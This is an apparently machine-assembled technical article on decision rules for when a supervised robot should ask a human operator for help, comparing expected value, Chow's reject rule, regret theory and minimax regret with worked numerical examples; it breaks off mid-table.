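# Regret theory and expected value as rules for when a robot asks for human help

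## The robot's choice and the expected-value rule

A robot that works under human supervision can usually get help from a person, who can look through its camera, answer a question or take over the controls. But people are slow and expensive compared with a cheap robot, they tire, and one operator may have ten robots to look after. The designer therefore has to give the robot a rule for when to ask.

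The standard rule uses expected value, the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. The robot asks for help when relying on its own judgement would lose more, on average, than taking up the operator's time. A rival rule comes from regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982 to explain how people choose under risk. In this theory, people compare what they got with what the option they turned down would have given them, and a big difference usually affects them disproportionately. Yue Wang, Longsheng Jiang and colleagues at Clemson University in South Carolina based a series of robot studies on the theory between 2015 and 2022, on the view that a robot working with people should choose somewhat as people do.

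Expected value is what the regret rule departs from, and the whole of it fits into a few lines of arithmetic.

### Cells, readings and services

In *Respect Your Emotion* (Jiang and Wang, 2019), a team of robots searches a large area. The area is divided into cells that each hold at most one object, and each robot has its own region to search. The team knows how many objects there are but not where they are. A robot moves from cell to cell with a cheap vision sensor, which returns "present" or "absent" at each one and may be wrong. The robot visits each cell only once, so it can't go back for an object it missed.

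At each cell, the robot can act on its own reading and move on, or ask the operator, who sits at a station, to look through its video camera. Each answered request counts as one service, and the number of services measures human effort. Jiang and Wang assume that the operator never makes a mistake. This strong assumption simplifies the problem, because the robot then chooses between risking an error with no human effort and avoiding that risk with a fixed amount of effort.

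The robot's choice depends on five quantities. The prior is the probability that a cell holds an object before the sensor reads it. Jiang and Wang draw it at random for each cell, between 0 and 0.2, so most cells are empty. The sensor's accuracy is the chance that it returns the right answer. This could differ between full and empty cells, but it is 0.7 for both in the milder of their two simulated conditions. The robot's confidence, p, is the probability that a particular reading is correct, calculated from the prior, the accuracy and the reading itself. The error cost, L, is the loss from acting on a wrong reading. It is 30 in the simulation, whether the robot overlooks an object or reports one that is not there. The request cost, h, is the cost of one service, including the wait. It is 1.5 for the robot at the head of the queue and rises by 1.5 for each place further back.

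Robots face the same choice in tasks other than searching. *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory* (Jiang and Wang, 2018) describes a warehouse robot with a clumsy gripper that can either pick an item off the shelf itself, and may drop it, or call over a worker, who has to leave other work.

### What one reading is worth

It is tempting to think that a sensor with an accuracy of 0.7 gives readings that deserve a confidence of 0.7. Mostly it doesn't.

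Take 1,000 cells with a prior of 0.1. On average 100 of them hold an object and 900 are empty. Among the 100 full cells the sensor returns "present" 70 times and "absent" 30 times. Among the 900 empty ones it returns "absent" 630 times and, wrongly, "present" 270 times. So there are 660 "absent" readings, of which 630 are right, and 340 "present" readings, of which only 70 are right. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result directly:

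p after "absent" = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.955

p after "present" = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

The sensor is equally accurate on empty and full cells, but its two readings differ greatly in value because there are 900 empty cells and only 100 full ones. Even a modest rate of false alarms on the empty cells produces more false alarms than true finds.

Jiang and Wang's formula for the probability of a correct detection is easy to misread. It averages over both possible readings, and with these numbers it gives 0.7 at every cell, whatever the prior. They add that the observation then updates this belief. If the robot used 0.7 without the update, its average cost of acting would be 0.3 × 30 = 9 everywhere, and with a request cost of 1.5 it would ask for help at every cell. The updated probability varies between cells, so the robot can use it to tell which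 ones deserve a second look.

### The asking threshold

Suppose the robot acts on its own reading. With probability p the reading is right and costs nothing, and with probability 1 − p it is wrong and costs L. The average cost of acting is therefore (1 − p)L. Asking costs h for certain. So the robot should ask when

(1 − p)L > h

and rearranging for p gives

p < 1 − h/L.

The right-hand side is the asking threshold, the confidence below which the robot asks. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. With L = 30 and h = 1.5 it is 0.95, and with h = 3 it is 0.90. Applied to the two readings above:

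| Reading | Confidence | Average cost of acting | Choice at h = 1.5 | Choice at h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Absent" | 0.955 | 1.36 | act | act |
| "Present" | 0.21 | 23.8 | ask | ask |

The robot asks the operator to check every apparent find and trusts every "absent" reading. At h = 1.5, the decision to trust "absent" readings is close, because acting on one has an average cost of 1.36. If the prior were 0.11 instead of 0.1, that average would be just above 1.5, and the robot would ask about those readings too. At h = 3, it would ask about them only if the prior were at least about 0.206, which is outside the range that Jiang and Wang use.

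Over the 1,000 cells with a prior of 0.1 and a request cost of 1.5, the robot requests 340 services, at a cost of 510, and misses 30 objects, for a loss of 900. The total is 1,410. Asking every time would cost 1,500, and never asking would lead to 300 errors, for a loss of 9,000. The robot's policy has the lowest total of the three, but it leaves 30 of the 100 objects in the field. Finding them would take 660 more services, at a cost of 990, to avoid losses of 900. Anyone who thinks the robot should make those extra requests in a real search and rescue operation probably thinks the loss from an overlooked victim is greater than 30, and the remedy is to raise L.

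If the probability and the two costs are right, no rule has a lower average cost in a single choice than the expected-value rule. At a cell with confidence p, the robot has two options, with average costs (1 − p)L and h, and the expected-value rule picks the option with the smaller average cost. Any other rule either picks the same option or picks one that is no better. Tossing a coin between the options gives an average somewhere between the two costs, so it can't do better either. This holds at every value of p, so it also holds for any mixture of cells the robot meets.

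The argument applies only to single choices. When several robots share one operator, a request from one makes the others wait longer, so the best choice for each robot may not be best for the team.

It also assumes that the average cost is the thing to minimise. Expected utility, a more general theory in economics, first converts each cost into a measure of how bad it is for whoever bears it, then takes the average. Jiang and Wang, in the warehouse paper, call expected value the simplest form of expected utility; under expected value, twice the cost is exactly twice as bad. If an owner considers a loss of 30 to be forty times as bad as a loss of 1.5, rather than twenty times, the asking threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the robot also asks after "absent" readings. Extra caution therefore doesn't prove regret, since an expected-utility maximiser can be just as cautious. Regret theory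 differs from both because it weighs the differences between the two options' outcomes, while expected utility values each outcome separately.

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers knew this threshold long before robots could ask for help. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input, and the result has been called Chow's rule ever since. Chow had derived the fixed-cost version by 1957, according to the history in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019).

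*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule in two steps. The classifier first finds the label with the lowest expected loss, given the input. It then rejects if that expected loss is greater than the loss from rejecting. When the two are equal, either choice is optimal. If any wrong label has loss L, rejecting has loss h, and p is the probability that the chosen label is correct, the condition for rejecting is again (1 − p)L > h.

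When there are only two labels, the system rejects whenever the probability of the positive label lies between c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejecting as a fraction of the cost of an error (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). For the search robot at h = 1.5, c is 0.05. An "absent" reading leaves a probability of 0.045 that the cell holds an object, just outside this range, and a "present" reading leaves 0.21, well inside it.

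Chow's rule does not quite match the search task, because the two differ in the first step. At a prior of 0.1, a "present" reading is wrong about four times in five, so a classifier following Chow's rule would choose "absent" before considering whether to reject. The robot that Jiang and Wang describe can only accept its own detection or ask. At this prior the difference doesn't affect the outcome. "Absent" would still be wrong 21% of the time, at an average cost of 6.2, so both machines ask. At a prior of 0.01, however, a "present" reading is right only 2.3% of the time. Chow's classifier would choose "absent", at an average cost of 0.69, while the robot would ask the operator to look, at a cost of 1.5. At that request cost, the two respond differently to a "present" reading wherever the prior is below about 0.022.

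The expected-value rule in the Clemson studies is the best way to choose between the robot's two options. A robot with a third option, to disregard its own sensor, could do better and would need fewer services.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong prices

All of this holds only if the inputs are right, and confidence is the easiest one to get wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct, so that nine in ten of the readings it makes with 0.9 confidence are right.

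Suppose dust on the lens reduces the sensor's accuracy to 60%, but the robot's software still assumes 70%. At a prior of 0.1, the software computes a confidence of 0.955 after a reading of "absent", and the robot acts. The correct confidence is 0.931, so the average cost of acting is 2.07, and the robot should have asked for help at a price of 1.5. An error of little more than two percentage points was enough to reverse the decision. An error in confidence can add up to L times its own size to the average cost of a choice. With L at 30, an error of five percentage points can add as much as 1.5, the full price of asking for help.

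Classifier researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2000. That year, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed using a separate threshold for each class to fix this.

The robot in *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) runs on a language model and executes an instruction, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected loss. As in the search task, the thresholds follow from a table of losses, which assigns 1 to an unneeded question, 5 to carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 20 to carrying out an unsafe one. One way to estimate the probabilities is to query the model ten times and count the votes. But the ten answers are often unanimous, and every unanimous vote for "clear" gets the same probability. If that probability is below the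 threshold for executing, the robot executes none of those instructions. This happened with two of the six model configurations Derner tested. The robot executed none of the clear instructions, and its losses on an outside benchmark averaged 0.49 per instruction. With a finer, calibrated estimate and the same decision rule, the two configurations' average losses fell to 0.13 and 0.09.

Asking a model how sure it is may be worse. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested six open vision-language models on the causes of simulated robot failures and found that the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. The models also asked for help just as often when the cost of a question changed fourfold. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on the robot's measured accuracy and on stated costs.

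When a model's probabilities are good, the plain threshold, known as Chow's rule, is hard to beat. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which days' predictions to send for review in an environmental monitoring task, where a missed event costs as much as a hundred reviews. Chow's rule sent 31% of days for review and cost 0.416 a day. A purpose-built method was slightly better at ranking the likely errors, but it sent 44% and cost 0.567. An older heuristic caught 93% of the errors, but it sent three-quarters of all days for review and cost 1.244, twice as much as having no review at all. These results come from a well-calibrated model working on the kind of data it was trained for, and those conditions favor Chow's rule.

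The robot's software can also misjudge h, the cost of the operator's time. This is less serious than a mistake in confidence, because it can never add more than the size of the error to the cost of one choice. Suppose the software uses h = 1.5, but the true cost is 3 because another robot is already waiting. At a cell with a prior of 0.15 and an "absent" reading, acting costs 2.1 on average. The robot asks because 2.1 is more than 1.5, but asking actually costs 3, so the mistake adds 0.9. These small additions accumulate over a thousand cells, and they all fall on the operator.

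The harder problem is deciding how heavily to penalize errors relative to requests for help. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) varies the ratio of the error penalty to the deferral penalty from 0.5 to 20, and the best threshold on the robot's uncertainty moves from accepting every prediction to deferring a large share of them. The paper leaves the choice of ratio to the user. Franc and colleagues point out that the two penalties may be in different units, such as missed objects and minutes of an operator's attention. As a partial solution, they suggest that the designer set a maximum error rate, or a minimum share of cases that the machine must handle alone, without specifying a penalty for asking. The optimal policy is still a threshold on expected loss. A fixed budget of operator time therefore leads to the same kind of rule, with the penalty for asking implied by the budget.

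Finally, the operator may be wrong. If the operator is right with probability a, asking costs h + (1 − a)L on average, and the asking threshold drops to a − h/L. At h = 1.5, an operator who is right 95% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, the same shift as doubling the request cost. Pathak and Krishna include this possibility in their simulation. Their robot has failed at a task and must either try the repair that fits its own diagnosis, which costs an extra 10 if the diagnosis is wrong, or ask a person, which costs 3. The simulated person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. The robot should ask when its confidence is below 0.59. If the person were always right, their formula would give a threshold of 0.70.

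### Where the regret rule came from

The first version of the Clemson search task had no human in it. In *Cost-Aware Bayesian Sequential Decision-Making for Search and Classification*, Wang, Hussein and colleagues (2012) considered a single imperfect sensor that could either decide what a cell contained or look again. Each cell held at most one object. The sensor updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule and stopped looking when another observation would cost more than it was likely to save. In one example an error costs 1 and a look costs 0.05, the same twenty-to-one ratio as in the later search simulation. After one "absent" observation, the chance of error is one in fifteen, or 0.067. Asking an infallible operator would then be worth 0.05, but a second look through the same sensor is not, so the search moves on.

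Wang (2015) then added a person to the decision loop in *Regret-based Bayesian sequential decision-making for human-agent collaborative search tasks*, an American Control Conference paper. It first derives the optimal division of work between manual and autonomous sensing, then deliberately departs from it by adding regret. The results are described in the abstract as "suboptimal but more human-like decisions". The justification comes from research on teams, where groups whose members share a mental model have done better than groups whose members have more accurate but less similar models. Wang (2016) followed with a journal version, *Regret-Based Automated Decision-Making Aids*.

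("Regret" has a second, unrelated use in machine learning, where it means the extra cost of a policy over some reference policy. Pathak and Krishna use the word in that way. Regret in the Clemson papers is the emotion.)

Regret had to be quantified before a robot could imitate it, so the next step was to measure it. Zhanrui Liao, Jiang and Wang presented a method for measuring regret in search tasks at the 2017 American Control Conference. Liao's *Quantitative Measures of Regret and Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis supervised by Wang, develops a measurement framework and builds it into the robot's decisions. Jiang and Wang refined the survey method in their 2018 warehouse paper and used one participant's measured regret to drive the ten simulated search robots in their 2019 work. They published a personalised model of human-like decisions in 2021. *Risk-aware Decision-making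 in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search* (Jiang and Wang, 2022) is the last paper on the search task in this line of research.

In 2015 Wang presented human-like choices as a sacrifice of optimality for the sake of the team. By 2022 Jiang and Wang were making the stronger claim that, in simulation, decisions based on regret theory are "more advantageous" than those based on expected value. If the probabilities and costs are correct, regret theory cannot achieve a lower average cost than expected value in a single choice, so the advantage must come from something else, such as a different measure of success or the way requests accumulate when ten robots share one operator.

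## How the regret rule compares the two options

Because expected utility values each outcome separately, it treats a loss of 30 as equally bad whether nothing could have prevented it or a request costing 1.5 would have. Loomes and Sugden thought people treat these two cases differently. So did David Bell, who published much the same theory that year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982). Bell argued that money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. Some people will give up money to avoid the regret of learning, after a decision, that another option would have turned out better, and their choices look like mistakes to an economist who counts only the money.

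### The 1982 theory

Regret theory compares two options state by state, where a state is one way the uncertain part of the world could turn out. Suppose option A gives outcome x in some state and option B gives outcome y. Let u(x) be how good x would be for the person if it happened without their choosing it, which Loomes and Sugden called choiceless utility. A person who chose A gets u(x) plus an adjustment, R(u(x) − u(y)), which is negative if B would have been better (regret) and positive if A was better (rejoicing). A person who chose B gets u(y) + R(u(y) − u(x)).

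Write d for u(x) − u(y). Subtracting what the person gets from B from what the person gets from A leaves

Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

which is the regret function. The person multiplies Q by the probability of each state, adds up the results and chooses A if the total is positive. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, point out that the version with R and the version with Q are equivalent, so it is enough to work with Q.

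Swapping the two options turns d into −d, and the formula then gives −Q(d), so Q is an odd function. A's advantage over B in a state is therefore exactly B's disadvantage against A, and the choice can't depend on which option the person considers first. Oddness also makes Q(0) = 0, so states in which both options lead to the same outcome drop out of the sum. Q is also increasing, because a larger advantage has to count for more than a smaller one.

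If Q is linear, the total is a multiple of the difference between the two expected utilities, so the theory recommends the same option as expected utility. Regret can therefore change a choice only when it is not proportional to the utility difference that causes it. For example, if R(d) = rd, then Q(d) = (1 + 2r)d, which is linear however large r is, so even strong regret leaves the recommendation unchanged.

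Regret theorists therefore assume that Q is convex for gains, so it gets steeper as a positive difference grows. One difference of 20 then weighs more than two differences of 10. Because Q is odd, it exaggerates large negative differences equally. Economists call this regret aversion, and nearly everything distinctive about the theory depends on it. Bleichrodt and colleagues measured Q in individual people and found that it was convex. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, also found that regret aversion predominates, but their participants did not show the risk attitudes the theory predicts.

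The regret rule also depends on which outcomes occur in the same state. Suppose that in three equally likely states, option A yields 1, 2 and 3, while option B yields 2, 3 and 1. Both options offer the same three outcomes with the same chances, so expected utility ranks them equally. But A is worse than B by 1 in two of the states and better by 2 in the third. If Q squares each difference and keeps its sign, the sum is −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, and the person prefers A. With a third option, pairings like this can produce preference cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither effect arises in the search robot's single choice, because a request has the same cost in every state and can be paired with the other option's outcomes in only one way.

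### The rule for the robot

For the robot, the two states are that its own reading is right and that it is wrong. Jiang and Wang write costs as negative numbers. With h and L as positive sizes, the comparison looks like this:

| | Reading right | Reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of asking | −h | −h |
| Outcome of acting | 0 | −L |
| Advantage of asking | −h | L − h |
| Weight | w(p) | 1 − w(p) |

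The robot asks when

w(p)Q(−h) + (1 − w(p))Q(L − h) > 0

after dividing both differences by a fixed cost range.

The Q(−h) term is the regret of a needless request, which took up the operator's time to confirm a reading the robot could have acted on without asking. The Q(L − h) term is the relief of a request that caught an error. Since Q is odd, this relief is as large as the regret the robot would have had if it had acted on the wrong reading. The rule therefore compares the regret of a needless request with the regret of an error that a request would have prevented, each with its own weight, and the robot makes the choice that avoids the larger weighted regret.

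When Q is linear and w(p) = p, the sum reduces to −ph + (1 − p)(L − h) = (1 − p)L − h. The robot asks for help when this is positive, which is the expected-value rule.

The formula assumes that the decision maker will find out how the other option would have turned out. In the search task, this is true after a request, since the operator's answer shows whether the robot's own reading was right. It usually isn't true after the robot acts without asking, because the robot never goes back and nobody learns which cell hid an overlooked object, although the team may notice at the end that some are missing. A person who never expects to hear about a particular miss may not dread it much. Somasundaram and Diecidue found that feedback affects people's attitudes to both risk and regret, but the robot's rule has no term for feedback, so it gives an error that nobody discovers the same weight as one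 discovered at once.

### One reading worked through

The easiest regret function to use by hand is Q(x) = x|x|, which squares a difference and keeps its sign. It is odd, increasing and convex for gains. With no probability weighting, w(p) is p.

The earlier "absent" reading at a cell with a prior of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.955, or more exactly 21/22, so 21 of every 22 such readings are right. With an error cost of 30 and a request cost of 1.5, asking for help loses 1.5 in each of those 21 cells and gains 28.5 in the one where the reading is wrong.

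| | 21 right readings | 1 wrong reading | Sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Q | 21 × (−1.5) = −31.5 | +28.5 | −3 | act |
| Squared differences | 21 × (−2.25) = −47.25 | +812.25 | +765 | ask |

(Dividing both sums by 22 turns the counts into probabilities and doesn't affect the choice.)

The regret rule favors asking for help by a very wide margin. The gain from catching the error is 19 times the cost of a needless request, which isn't enough to outweigh 21 needless requests. The regret rule squares that ratio to 361, which is more than enough. The robot's information about the cell and the prices of the two options are the same in both rows.

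Without probability weighting, the robot asks when Q(L − h)/Q(h) is greater than p/(1 − p), the odds that its reading is right. At this cell the odds are 21 to 1, so the robot asks only if the ratio is above 21.

### The curves in the 2019 paper

Jiang and Wang use a different regret function:

Q(x) = α1 sinh(α2 x) + α3 x

The hyperbolic sine, sinh(z), is (e^z − e^(−z))/2. It is almost linear near zero and grows almost exponentially further out, so it roughly preserves the proportions between small differences but exaggerates large ones. The three parameters differ from person to person, and researchers estimate them from people's choices. Jiang and Wang require all three to be positive, which makes the curve convex for gains regardless of the data. The form can describe someone who is only slightly averse to regret, but it cannot describe someone whose Q flattens out at large differences.

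For probabilities they use a function that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998:

w(p) = exp(−β1(−log p)^β2)

When β1 and β2 both equal 1, the weight on being right, w(p), equals the robot's confidence p. When β1 = 1 and β2 = 0.65, the weighting lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, so a confidence of 0.955 gets a weight of 0.87 and a confidence of 0.21 gets a weight of 0.26. The weight on being wrong is 1 − w(p).

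Jiang and Wang acknowledge that probability weighting and the cost range are both additions to the 1982 theory. They justify the weighting with evidence that people's subjective probabilities are biased, and the range with evidence that people judge a cost partly by the spread of costs they face.

The weighting can change decisions on its own. Suppose Q is linear, so that disproportionate regret plays no part, and the weights from the example are applied to the "absent" reading. The weight on being wrong rises from 0.045 to 0.127, and the sum becomes −0.873 × 1.5 + 0.127 × 28.5, or about +2.3, so the robot asks. If a robot with both Q and w makes more requests than one that follows the expected-value rule, the extra requests may come from regret, from the weighting or from both. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to run the simulation with only Q and then with only w.

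The cost range, which is used to rescale all costs to lie between −1 and 0, can change the robot's decision when Q is the hyperbolic sine. It has no effect on the decision when Q(x) = x|x|, because it then divides the whole sum by the same positive number. Suppose α1 = 1, α2 = 4 and α3 = 1, with no probability weighting. If the range is 30, the two differences become 0.05 and 0.95, the ratio of their hyperbolic sine values is about 93, and the robot asks after the "absent" reading. If the range is 300, perhaps because some other mistake in the same operation could cost that much, the differences shrink to 0.005 and 0.095, where the curve is nearly straight. The ratio is then 19.4, which is below 21, so the robot acts, even though neither the cell nor the person whose regret the robot copies has changed. The designer's choice of range is therefore part of the rule and needs as much justification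 as the choice of L or h.

Jiang and Wang also leave out the utility function. The 1982 theory applies Q to differences in utility, but the robot's rule applies it directly to differences in cost. The rule therefore can't separate the ordinary caution of an expected-utility maximiser from regret, because Q has to account for both. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the utility function, u, before they measure Q.

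### Regret as a worst case and regret as a running total

"Regret" has two other technical meanings that could be confused with the one used here. The statistician Leonard Savage described one of them, minimax regret, in 1951. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in that state. The decision maker finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

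In the search task, the largest regret from asking is 1.5, which occurs when the reading was right. The largest regret from acting is 28.5. Under minimax regret, the robot therefore asks whenever it is less than certain, because minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. Even a robot that was 99.99% sure a cell was empty would call the operator. The regret rule weights the same two differences by how likely they are, and at 99.99% the robot would act even under the squared version.

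In machine learning, regret means cumulative regret, which is the extra loss an algorithm incurs over many decisions compared with a reference policy, often the best policy in hindsight. This measure doesn't exaggerate large differences, and a low figure means that the algorithm lost little more than the reference policy would have while it learned.

The two ideas can conflict. Over 1,000 cells with a prior of 0.1, the expected-value rule has an average total cost of 1,410. A robot that follows the squared regret rule asks at every cell, for a total cost of 1,500. Its cumulative regret relative to the expected-value policy is therefore 90.

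### Regret in the Colorado robots

A group at the University of Colorado Boulder has also designed robots to minimise regret, in a sense like Savage's. In *Let's Collaborate*, Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian (2022) consider a robot arm that has to build a small arch from blocks. It can build within reach of a person, who may help, stay out of the way or move the blocks. It can also build out of reach, which takes more energy. For each fixed way the person might behave, they define regret as the energy the robot uses minus the least energy that any other strategy would have used against the same behaviour. The robot then chooses the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

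In their worked example, the numbers are:

| Where the robot builds | Cost if the person interferes | Cost if not | Regret if the person interferes | Regret if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Out of reach | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

A planner that minimises worst-case energy use has the robot build out of the person's reach, where the worst case is 5, compared with 7 within reach. A planner that minimises the largest regret has it build within reach, where the largest regret is 2, compared with 4 out of reach. Muvvala and colleagues consider the second robot friendlier because it gives the person a chance to cooperate while still guaranteeing that the arch gets built within a fixed energy budget.

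Unlike the Clemson robots, the minimax-regret robot needs no estimate of how likely the person is to interfere. If the person interferes nine times out of ten, the regret rule with squared differences scores building within reach at 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 16 = −2, so a robot following that rule builds out of reach. The minimax-regret robot starts within reach whatever the probability of interference.

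A regret-minimizing robot can respond to what the person has already done. When the arch task was run on a real arm, the person moved one of the supports, and the robot finished the job out of the person's reach. It used 6 units of energy, whereas a robot that had assumed the worst from the start would have used 4. In a second task, lining up three blocks, the robot retreated when the person interfered, then cooperated when a later move by the person made that possible again. This flexibility requires more computation. Raising the energy budget in the arch task from 10 to 18 increased the memory needed to work out a strategy from about 6 to 22 gigabytes. *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023) keeps the same notion of regret, measured against the best action the robot could have taken had it known the person's reaction in advance.

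The group's 2025 work is harder to classify because its publicity describes regret, while its central mathematical concept is admissibility. The group presented the study, *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024), at an AI conference in August 2025. In *Robot regret*, a CU Boulder news article about the study, Lahijanian describes the robot's aim as "you try to take an action that you won't regret." A strategy is admissible unless another strategy weakly dominates it, meaning that the other strategy's cost is never higher, whatever the person does, and is lower in at least one case.

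The definition of admissibility doesn't involve regret, and admissibility and minimax regret can give different answers. In the table above, building within reach is better if the person leaves the blocks alone, and building out of reach is better if the person interferes. Neither option dominates the other, so both are admissible, but minimax regret selects only one. For the search robot, asking is better when the reading is wrong and acting is better when it is right. Both options are therefore admissible at every confidence short of certainty, so admissibility gives no threshold for asking.

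An admissible strategy lets a robot keep going when no strategy can guarantee success. In one of the 2025 examples, a person can undo every move of a robot that is building an arch. A planner that requires a guarantee finds no strategy, whereas a robot with an admissible strategy keeps trying to build. However, admissible strategies can be too optimistic. In a grid-based game, Muvvala and colleagues found that an admissible robot could leave a route that was certain to reach the goal for one that depended on the other player's cooperation. They therefore added a stricter class of strategies, which never give up a guarantee of success once the robot has one.

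Lahijanian's remark fits the 2022 robot better than the one in the article. In the 2025 paper, regret-minimising strategies appear only in the conclusion, as an idea for future work.

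## When the regret rule asks more often, and when less

At some level of confidence, a decision maker is indifferent between asking and acting. In their warehouse paper, Jiang and Wang use this point to measure regret. They find the probability at which a person is indifferent between the robot and the worker, then calculate Q from it. Calculating the probability from a known Q instead gives the regret rule's asking threshold. Jiang and Wang don't do this in their 2018 and 2019 papers, so the thresholds, proofs and worked examples that follow are new calculations from their formula. With a convex Q and no probability weighting, whether the regret rule asks more or less often than the expected value rule depends only on whether a request costs more or less than half as much as an error.

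### The threshold and the crossing point

The robot asks when w(p)Q(−h) + (1 − w(p))Q(L − h) is positive. Since Q is odd, Q(−h) equals −Q(h), and collecting the terms in w(p) gives

w(p) < Q(L − h) / (Q(h) + Q(L − h)).

Without weighting, w(p) equals p, and the right-hand side is the asking threshold. If Q is also linear, the fraction reduces to (L − h)/L, which is the expected-value threshold, 1 − h/L.

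Now suppose that Q is strictly convex for gains. A straight line from the origin to a point on such a curve gets steeper as the point moves to the right, so Q(x)/x, the weight per unit of difference, grows with x. If h is less than half of L, then L − h is greater than h and gets more weight per unit:

Q(L − h)/Q(h) > (L − h)/h.

If this ratio is r, the threshold is r/(1 + r), which rises with r. The regret threshold is therefore above the expected-value threshold, and the robot asks at some levels of confidence where it would act under the expected-value rule. If h is more than half of L, the inequality reverses, so the regret threshold is lower and the robot acts at some levels of confidence where it would ask under the expected-value rule. If h is exactly half of L, the two differences are equal and both thresholds are 0.5, whatever the shape of Q.

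For Q(x) = x|x|, the thresholds are:

| h/L | Request cost when L = 30 | Expected-value threshold | Regret threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 0.30 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

About a third of the readings in the search task fall inside the narrow gap in the first row. At a request cost of 1.5, the expected-value rule accepts a reading if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20, while the regret rule requires a chance below 1 in 362. If every request cost 1.5 regardless of the queue, with priors spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and a sensor accuracy of 0.7, the expected-value rule would ask at about 63% of cells and the regret rule at about 98%.

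A more convex Q sharpens the contrast without moving the crossing point. If Q raises differences to a power k and keeps their sign, the odds at the threshold are ((L − h)/h)^k. A power of 1 gives expected value, and a power of 2 gives the table above. As k grows, the rule approaches Savage's minimax regret, with a threshold of 1 when h is less than L/2 and 0 when h is greater.

The request costs in the 2019 simulation fall on both sides of the crossing. In the milder condition, each place in the queue adds 1.5 to the request cost, so the tenth and last robot has a request cost of 15. That is exactly half the error cost, so a convex Q doesn't reduce asking for any robot. In the harsher condition, each place adds 10. The first robot has a request cost of 10, and squared regret raises its threshold from 0.67 to 0.80. The second has a request cost of 20, and squared regret lowers its threshold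 from 0.33 to 0.20.

The proof requires Q to be convex from zero, and people's curves may not be. The median curve that Bleichrodt and colleagues measured starts off concave. If a difference of one-fifth of the range weighs 1, a difference of four-fifths weighs 3.18, whereas on a straight line it would weigh 4. When a request is one-fifth as bad as an error, this gives a threshold of 0.76, against 0.80 for expected value. A robot that copied the median participant would therefore ask less often than one using expected value, even though a request is much less bad than an error. However, this result depends heavily on one measured point. A check question gave a two-fifths difference a weight of about 2.8, whereas the main procedure gave it about 1.5. Rebuilding the curve from the higher value gives a threshold of about 0.85, so the robot would again ask more often than under expected value.

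### Insurance and near-certain losses

Jiang and Wang attribute two common habits to regret. People buy insurance, accepting a small, certain loss to avoid an unlikely but large one. They also gamble when a loss is very likely and the certain alternative is a loss nearly as large.

The two halves of the table match these habits, with the request cost as the insurance premium. Suppose an error costs 30 and the robot is 90% confident. Its average loss from acting is 3, but under squared regret it would ask at any request cost up to 7.5. If it is only 10% confident, its average loss from acting is 27, but it would not ask at any request cost above 22.5.

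The direction changes because the large difference moves from one side of the comparison to the other. When the penalty for asking is small, the large difference is the loss from an error that asking could have prevented, but when the penalty is large, it is the penalty for asking unnecessarily. For example, someone facing a 90% chance of losing 30 may refuse to pay 25 to avoid it, because the payment would be wasted one time in ten and would save only 5 the other nine times.

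So the same person can be risk-averse at one price and risk-seeking at another. A designer who gives a robot a regret-averse Q to make it careful gets one that asks often when the operator costs nothing, but may hardly ask at all when the operator is expensive, even if the robot's readings are poor.

### What probability weighting adds

*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) reports that empirical estimates of the weighting function lie above the true probability for low probabilities and below it for higher ones, crossing at about one-third. Prelec's one-parameter formula crosses at 1/e, or about 0.37.

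The robot's rule applies w to the probability that the reading is right. The weighting understates probabilities above 0.37, which raises the threshold below which the robot asks, and overstates those below 0.37, which lowers it. With a linear Q, the threshold reaches 0.37 when the loss from asking is about 63% of the loss from an error. Weighting alone therefore makes the robot ask more often than it would under expected value when the loss from asking is below that level, and less often when it is above.

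A convex Q switches at 0.5. For requests that cost less than half the error, the two components push the same way, toward asking. They also agree above 0.63, where both discourage it. Between the two points they pull apart, as the third and fourth rows of this table show for squared differences and a Prelec exponent of 0.65:

| h/L | Expected value | Squared differences only | Weighting only | Both |
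|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.815 | 0.937 |
| 0.52 | 0.480 | 0.460 | 0.537 | 0.508 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.417 | 0.276 |
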